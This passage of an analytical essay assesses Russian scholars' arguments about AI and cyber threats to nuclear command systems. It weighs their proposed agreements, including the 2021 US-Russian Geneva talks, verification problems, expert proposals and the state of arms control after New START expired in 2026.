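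Romashkina and Stefanovich add that tracking would be truly destabilizing only if the attacker also had weapons that could quickly reach the most remote places where nuclear forces operate. A simple calculation shows why. A mobile launcher that moves at 40 km/h can be anywhere within 20 km of its last known position after half an hour, an area of about 1,260 square kilometers. After five minutes it can have gone only about 3.3 km, and the area shrinks to about 35 square kilometers. Cutting the flight time to a sixth therefore cuts the area to a thirty-sixth. (Roads and terrain would shrink both areas, and a weapon that received new data in flight would depend less on speed.)

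Their evidence that such weapons exist comes from 2025, when Ukrainian saboteurs attacked Russian long-range bombers and Israel struck missile and nuclear sites in Iran. The authors conclude that drones and other remotely controlled weapons, including ones activated close to their targets, could disable nuclear forces. But because the Ukrainian operation hit aircraft at known bases, it is good evidence that bombers on the ground are vulnerable and poor evidence about missile launchers hidden in forests or submarines at sea. These examples fall far short of the authors' own condition that the weapons must threaten every part of the nuclear forces.

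AI could also help the defender. Romashkina and Stefanovich argue that combining intelligence from every source would make it much harder to prepare a disarming strike in secret. Better patrol routes would keep launchers and submarines away from danger. AI in command systems could probably get launch orders through under any conditions, and AI on board a missile could help it evade defenses. They write that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle, Poseidon underwater vehicle and Burevestnik cruise missile may carry such systems.

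If all this worked, it would strengthen retaliation and weaken the case for striking first. But the same tools can often be used for a first strike too. Software that spots an enemy preparing to attack can also find that enemy's launchers, and a missile that evades defenses is useful for either kind of strike. An opponent who sees only the improved capability cannot reliably tell which use its owner intends. Intrusion also remains a danger, because an autonomous system that delivers orders "under any strategic conditions" would be a very valuable target for the kind of intruder Romashkina described in 2023.

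The authors say AI might strengthen deterrence if countries introduce it in a "balanced and constructive manner". They say it could increase stability with international oversight, or at least enough cooperation for countries to understand how it affects strategic nuclear forces. They also warn against adopting it piecemeal, without properly assessing the consequences. These aims are sensible but give a military planner little guidance, because the authors do not say which uses are balanced or what an overseer would inspect.

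### Human control

Joe Biden's administration tried to win international support for keeping meaningful human control over AI, above all in nuclear command. Romashkina and Stefanovich object that its initiatives did not cover all the effects AI could have in such a sensitive field, but they do not name any that were left out.

The rest of the chapter supports a stronger version of their objection. A rule that a person must order any launch does not restrict AI that tracks an enemy's submarines, which they consider more dangerous than AI in the command system. The rule also does not ensure that the person exercises real judgment. They cite estimates that "The Gospel", Israel's target-selection system in Gaza, identifies between 3,000 and 15,000 targets a month, which a commander then reviews. The higher figure would leave about three minutes for each target, even if reviews were spread evenly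 around the clock. Romashkina and Stefanovich report doubts that people can check so many properly, but they do not apply this to nuclear warning, where officers may also have only minutes.

The American position covered more than the final order. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use, and "informing" includes at least part of early warning. The promise does not cover AI used to find an opponent's forces, so the objection still has some merit.

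The authors find no detailed official Chinese position on AI and strategic stability. They note that Beijing has supported the general principle of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, citing the November 2024 meeting between Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima.

For Russia, they quote Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, who said in December 2024 that for decisions on nuclear use, "replacing humans is currently inappropriate". They add that under the 2024 principles the president makes the decision. The Russian position is narrower than the American promise because it does not cover the analysis that reaches the president or the systems that carry out the order. The word "currently" also leaves room for a change of policy, and in 2023 Stefanovich described the sort of crisis in which a government might make one.

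## The agreements she proposes and the obstacles to them

Romashkina proposes reducing these dangers mainly through diplomacy. She makes her proposals in the 2019 essay, the Stimson annex and the 2023 book. The book's conclusion, which has no single named author, repeats much of her 2019 list and adds a few items.

### From shared definitions to a convention

Romashkina's most modest proposal, made in her 2019 essay, is that Russia, the United States and China agree on what strategic stability is, how dangerous ICT threats are and how to estimate the likelihood of deliberate and accidental attacks. This would not help officers who have minutes to judge a warning, but it could help earlier in a crisis. If the three countries had agreed that accidental infections are common, officials who found malicious software in a command network would have one more reason not to assume it was a deliberate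 attack. The 2023 book suggests starting with the glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognized nuclear powers agreed in 2016 to refine. China led the group that wrote the first edition, so it is already involved.

Next, she wants "a clear agreement on the probable response" if a country detects an ICT attack on its strategic nuclear forces. She doesn't say what the response should be. An agreement to contact the other side and hold fire during an investigation would slow a crisis down, while an agreement on retaliation might deter attackers but could speed a crisis up. Romashkina and colleagues lean towards retaliation in the conclusion of their book. They want diplomats to agree on lists of critical nuclear infrastructure, and would treat any attempt to affect it through ICT as an attempted disarming strike. This would make the threshold clearer but leave leaders less room to treat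 an intrusion as espionage or the work of a third party.

The calmer version has a precedent in a September 1971 agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The wording predates malicious software but is broad enough to cover it.

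In the Stimson annex, Romashkina goes further and calls for a document that "politically obliges" Russia and the United States not to attack each other's strategic control systems with ICT. A political commitment needs no ratification and carries no legal penalty. In a crisis, an officer who wanted to break into the other side's command network would have to ask a leader to break a public promise. A defender who found an intruder would have slightly more reason to suspect a third party. These effects are small if neither side trusts the other. But this is her best proposal, because it addresses the danger she ranks highest and asks governments to give up little else.

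Limiting offensive ICT or giving it up altogether would be far more ambitious. If this worked, it would remove some of the tools before a crisis began. But Romashkina doesn't say what governments would count or where they would set the limit. She also cites estimates that more than 30 states have offensive cyberweapons, so limits on two or three countries would leave most of them unrestricted.

Her most ambitious proposal for nuclear forces is a convention banning the harmful use of ICT against them. It could bind the third parties that a US-Russian pledge leaves out. Its drafters would have to define harm, which would be difficult in some cases. For example, jamming a satellite that carries both nuclear and conventional messages might be an ordinary act of war or a breach of the convention.

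In a 2023 article in the journal *Diplomaticheskaya sluzhba*, Romashkina considers an even broader measure, an international regime prohibiting "information (including cybernetic) weapons". She argues in its abstract that a war could start by mistake because states have no universal method of identifying an attacker, no criteria for when a cyberattack counts as an armed attack, and no common principles for investigating incidents. Although these gaps are good reasons to want such a regime, they also raise doubts about whether anyone could enforce it.

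### The Geneva dialogue of 2021

Russia and the United States came closest to discussing her agenda after Putin and Biden met in Geneva on 16 June 2021. Delegations led by Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, and Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, met in July and September. They agreed to form two working groups, one on future arms control and one on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". Officials from the two countries' security councils held separate consultations on cybersecurity.

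Romashkina writes in the annex that the two sides wanted different things from these consultations. The Americans wanted Russia to suppress criminal gangs that were attacking US companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The Russians were willing to discuss this, and their ambassador reported "small but concrete results", but they also wanted to discuss attacks on military command systems. Ryabkov spoke of a new "security equation" that would include missile defense, non-nuclear strategic weapons, space and cybersecurity. Romashkina accuses the Americans of seeking one-sided advantages and ignoring Russian concerns.

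In May 2021, ransomware attacks led to the shutdown of a major American meat producer and the largest fuel pipeline on the US East Coast. Romashkina mentions the attack on the meat processor as if it were a small matter beside strategic stability. At the summit, Biden gave Putin a list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors that he wanted to be off limits. This was also a proposal to protect certain targets, though not the ones Moscow cared about most.

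The dialogue ended in 2022. In the 2023 book, Romashkina accuses the United States of unilaterally abandoning the previous year's cyber agreements and using the "special military operation", Moscow's term for its invasion of Ukraine, as a pretext. *The Growing Push to Halt and Reverse the New Nuclear Arms Race*, from the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, instead blames Putin's "illegal invasion" for derailing the strategic stability talks.

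In both versions Washington broke off contact, but they differ over whether it had good reason. Hers is less convincing because calling a full-scale invasion a pretext assumes that the Americans wanted to leave anyway, and she offers no evidence of this. She also doesn't identify the agreements they left. In the annex, she had described consultations and some cooperation against hackers, but no agreement on military systems. She had even reported the Russian foreign ministry's view that binding agreements were premature.

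Geneva shows that the two governments can discuss ICT when their presidents want them to, but also that such talks may stop when relations collapse, which is when a mistaken launch is most likely.

### How closely she follows Moscow

Romashkina's proposals are close to official Russian policy, though that doesn't make them unsound. Putin called in September 2020 for a US-Russian agreement on preventing incidents in the information space, and Russia has raised the control of information weapons at the UN since 1998. In the annex she quotes six senior Russian officials, including Putin and the head of the Foreign Intelligence Service, and no American ones.

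Her silence about Russian operations is a bigger problem. In her parts of the 2023 book, she discusses American cyber strategies, the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities and an Israeli air strike on alleged hackers in Gaza, but mentions Russian interference in the US election only as an accusation that harmed diplomacy. She writes that the accusation prevented a meeting between the Russian and American presidents in 2017, but Putin and Trump met in Hamburg that July. Trump said they had discussed a joint cybersecurity unit, then backed away from the idea within a day.

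The Russian foreign ministry takes the same position more bluntly. In *International information security is a way to peace, not war*, Lyukmanov (2023) denies that there is hard evidence of malicious Russian ICT activity. Yet the United States, Britain and the European Union have blamed Russia for an attack that disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe as the invasion began. In *Governance of cyberspace and the malicious use of information and communications technology*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Pytlak notes that destructive cyber operations in the Russia-Ukraine war are extensively documented. If Moscow denies ever carrying out such attacks, other governments will find it harder to trust its promise to refrain from them.

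### Can anyone verify an agreement?

Under New START, each side could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and inspectors could visit bases to check. Offensive software is much harder to count because its owner can copy it in seconds and hide it anywhere. Showing it to an inspector would reveal the flaw it exploits, which the other side could then fix. An inspector searching for it would need access to some of a country's most secret networks. An accused state could deny involvement, or claim that it had only been spying, since spying and attack software can look alike.

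Alexei Arbatov, a leading Russian arms control specialist, expresses similar doubts in the foreword to Romashkina's monograph. He considers it "hardly realistic" to expect specific agreements limiting ICT in the foreseeable future, and sees no way at present to extend arms control to cyberweapons. He describes the voluntary provisions that all 193 UN members approved in March 2021 as very far from what states quietly do. He still wants talks to continue, and warns that abandoning traditional nuclear arms control would rule out later cooperation on ICT.

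Romashkina concedes in the annex that verification "may seem insoluble". She replies that ICT makes nuclear war more likely for everyone, that the great powers will come to see that they are equally vulnerable, and that history shows such awareness leads to compromise. She also argues that the great powers don't have to control every technology now, because if Russia and the United States keep negotiating, later agreements can cover weapons that today's cannot. This argument is close to Arbatov's position. She rejects the alternative of unrestricted rivalry as "a direct path to disaster".

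Her historical argument is only partly right. The United States and the Soviet Union could devastate each other by the early 1960s, which gave them a reason to agree on limits, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. By then they could check compliance by using satellites to count missile silos. Washington and Moscow now have a similar reason to limit ICT attacks, but they have no way to check compliance.

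States may also disagree about how vulnerable they are. Each side in the Cold War knew that many of the other's missiles would get through, but no government can be sure how exposed its own networks are. A government that thinks it is ahead has less reason to bargain. States also regularly use ICT against each other for espionage and sabotage, so a ban would have to change current practice, whereas no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

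The comparison works better for Cold War agreements that didn't limit numbers. The Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963, the 1971 notification agreement and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea dealt with communication and behavior. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the two sides also promised not to interfere with the satellites and other means they used to verify compliance. These precedents support Romashkina's proposed political commitment quite well, but they offer little support for her proposed limits on offensive ICT.

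### What American and Russian experts proposed

A group of American, British and Russian experts worked on the same problem in 2020 and 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), from the nonprofit that convened them, contains six proposals for the United States and Russia:

- not to interfere with each other's nuclear weapons, command or warning systems;
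- to look for ways of separating nuclear systems from conventional ones;
- to keep improving the cybersecurity of their own nuclear systems;
- to share more information and communicate more when tensions rise;
- to require the same level of approval for a cyber operation that could disrupt nuclear deterrence as for the use of nuclear weapons;
- to drop policies that threaten a nuclear response to a cyberattack.

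Stefanovich took part, as did Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile force. Romashkina is not on the list of participants. The participants did not necessarily agree with every proposal.

The group accepted that verification might be impossible, and several of its proposals would work without it. A government can protect its own systems whatever its rival does. The approval rule, which has no counterpart in Romashkina's proposals, would stop an intelligence agency or a military unit from starting a nuclear crisis without the president's knowledge.

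The first proposal resembles her political commitment, but it would also ban spying inside the other side's nuclear command systems. This wider ban could lead to far fewer alarms but make each one more worrying, because a larger share of the intrusions would be sabotage. As an invented example, suppose a country finds 100 intrusions over several years, 90 for spying and 10 for sabotage. If a pledge cut sabotage to 2 cases and left spying alone, about 2% of intrusions would be sabotage, down from 10%. If a wider pledge also cut spying to 9 cases, the country would find only 11 intrusions, but about 18% of them would be sabotage.

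Fewer alarms are probably better, since any of them could come during a crisis. But governments would be reluctant to stop spying on the weapons they fear most. The Nuclear Threat Initiative plays down the loss, arguing that such intelligence would probably not be decisive. Intelligence agencies may well disagree, because access to a command network might reveal preparations for an attack.

The last proposal has a large loophole, a possible exception for cyberattacks that severely affect nuclear command or warning systems. These are the attacks Russia's deterrence principles cover, so Moscow could probably accept the proposal without changing that part of its policy.

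To improve communication, the experts want both sides to use the existing cyber hotline within hours of a suspicious incident. They also propose reviving the idea of a joint center for missile launch data. In 2000 the US and Russian presidents agreed to open one in Moscow, where officers from both countries would work together around the clock. Disputes over taxes and liability delayed it, as did Russian concern about US missile defense. An attempt to revive it in 2009 also failed, and the center never opened.

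A virtual center would avoid some of these problems, and other countries could join. During a false alarm like the one in June 1980, officers could compare their own data with another country's. This would help most if the suspected attacker were a third country, since few leaders would stake their survival on reassurance from the country they suspected. The center's history is also a reason for caution about Romashkina's more ambitious plans, because the two governments failed to open a single office when relations were much better than they are now.

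### Quantum cryptography

Romashkina's main technical remedy, quantum cryptography, protects messages in transit but not the computers at either end. She is wrong to call it the only type of encryption with strictly proven strength, since Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, is unbreakable when used properly. An attacker may not be able to read a quantum signal but can still cut the link by disturbing it, and a loss of communications is one of the dangers she describes. Western security agencies, including the US National Security Agency, prefer post-quantum algorithms, which run on ordinary computers and rely on mathematical problems thought to be hard even for quantum ones.

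### The state of the talks

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits on the US and Russian arsenals. Putin had offered to respect its central limits for another year, but according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), Trump did not take up the offer. Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov has promised that Russia will keep to the limits as long as the United States does (PBS, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*).

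Negotiators who met in the United Arab Emirates that week agreed that new arms talks should start quickly, according to Africanews' *US, Russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires* (2026). News On AIR's *US and Russia to resume high-level military talks* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia also decided to resume a high-level military dialogue that had stopped shortly before the invasion of Ukraine. This channel could help with the dangers Romashkina describes sooner than a new treaty could, since officers could use it to ask about a suspicious intrusion. But the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on new limits that month.

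China is a further obstacle, because Romashkina's first steps require its agreement. The Trump administration wants multilateral talks, but China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a conference in Geneva that it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect Beijing to join trilateral talks, the broadcaster TRT World reports. Shen argued that China's arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. That is a reason to refuse numerical limits but hardly one to refuse a pledge on command systems, since a country with fewer weapons may have even more to lose if an intruder cuts them off.

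In his part of the 2023 book, Stefanovich prefers talks among all five recognized nuclear powers. He suggests that they issue a joint statement on the consequences of interfering with nuclear command and discuss how to attribute attacks. He also suggests that each explain the purpose of any capability that another finds threatening. He thinks it would be naive to expect a quick breakthrough.

Romashkina explains in her chapter on diplomacy that progress at the UN has been slow because Russia wants binding rules for ICT, while the United States considers existing law sufficient. In 2018, 119 states voted for a Russian resolution containing rules of responsible behavior, and 45, mostly Western, voted against. In 2021 the General Assembly adopted a joint Russian-American draft by consensus, but the rules remained voluntary. Lumiste (2023), in *There and Back Again?*, describes a continuing dispute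 between Russia and Western states over whether the laws of war apply in cyberspace.

The two sides also disagree about what to control. Arbatov writes that Russia, China and their partners mainly fear that ICT will be used to turn their own populations against them, while Western governments stress freedom of information and want narrower rules on military use. A ban on "information weapons" could therefore cover political speech as well as attacks on warning systems, and Western governments are unlikely to accept it.

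In July 2025 the UN working group on ICT security ended by agreeing to create a permanent forum, without settling whether states need new binding law. Every UN member can take part, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A narrow pledge on nuclear command would probably be easier to agree among the five recognized nuclear powers, or between the United States and Russia.
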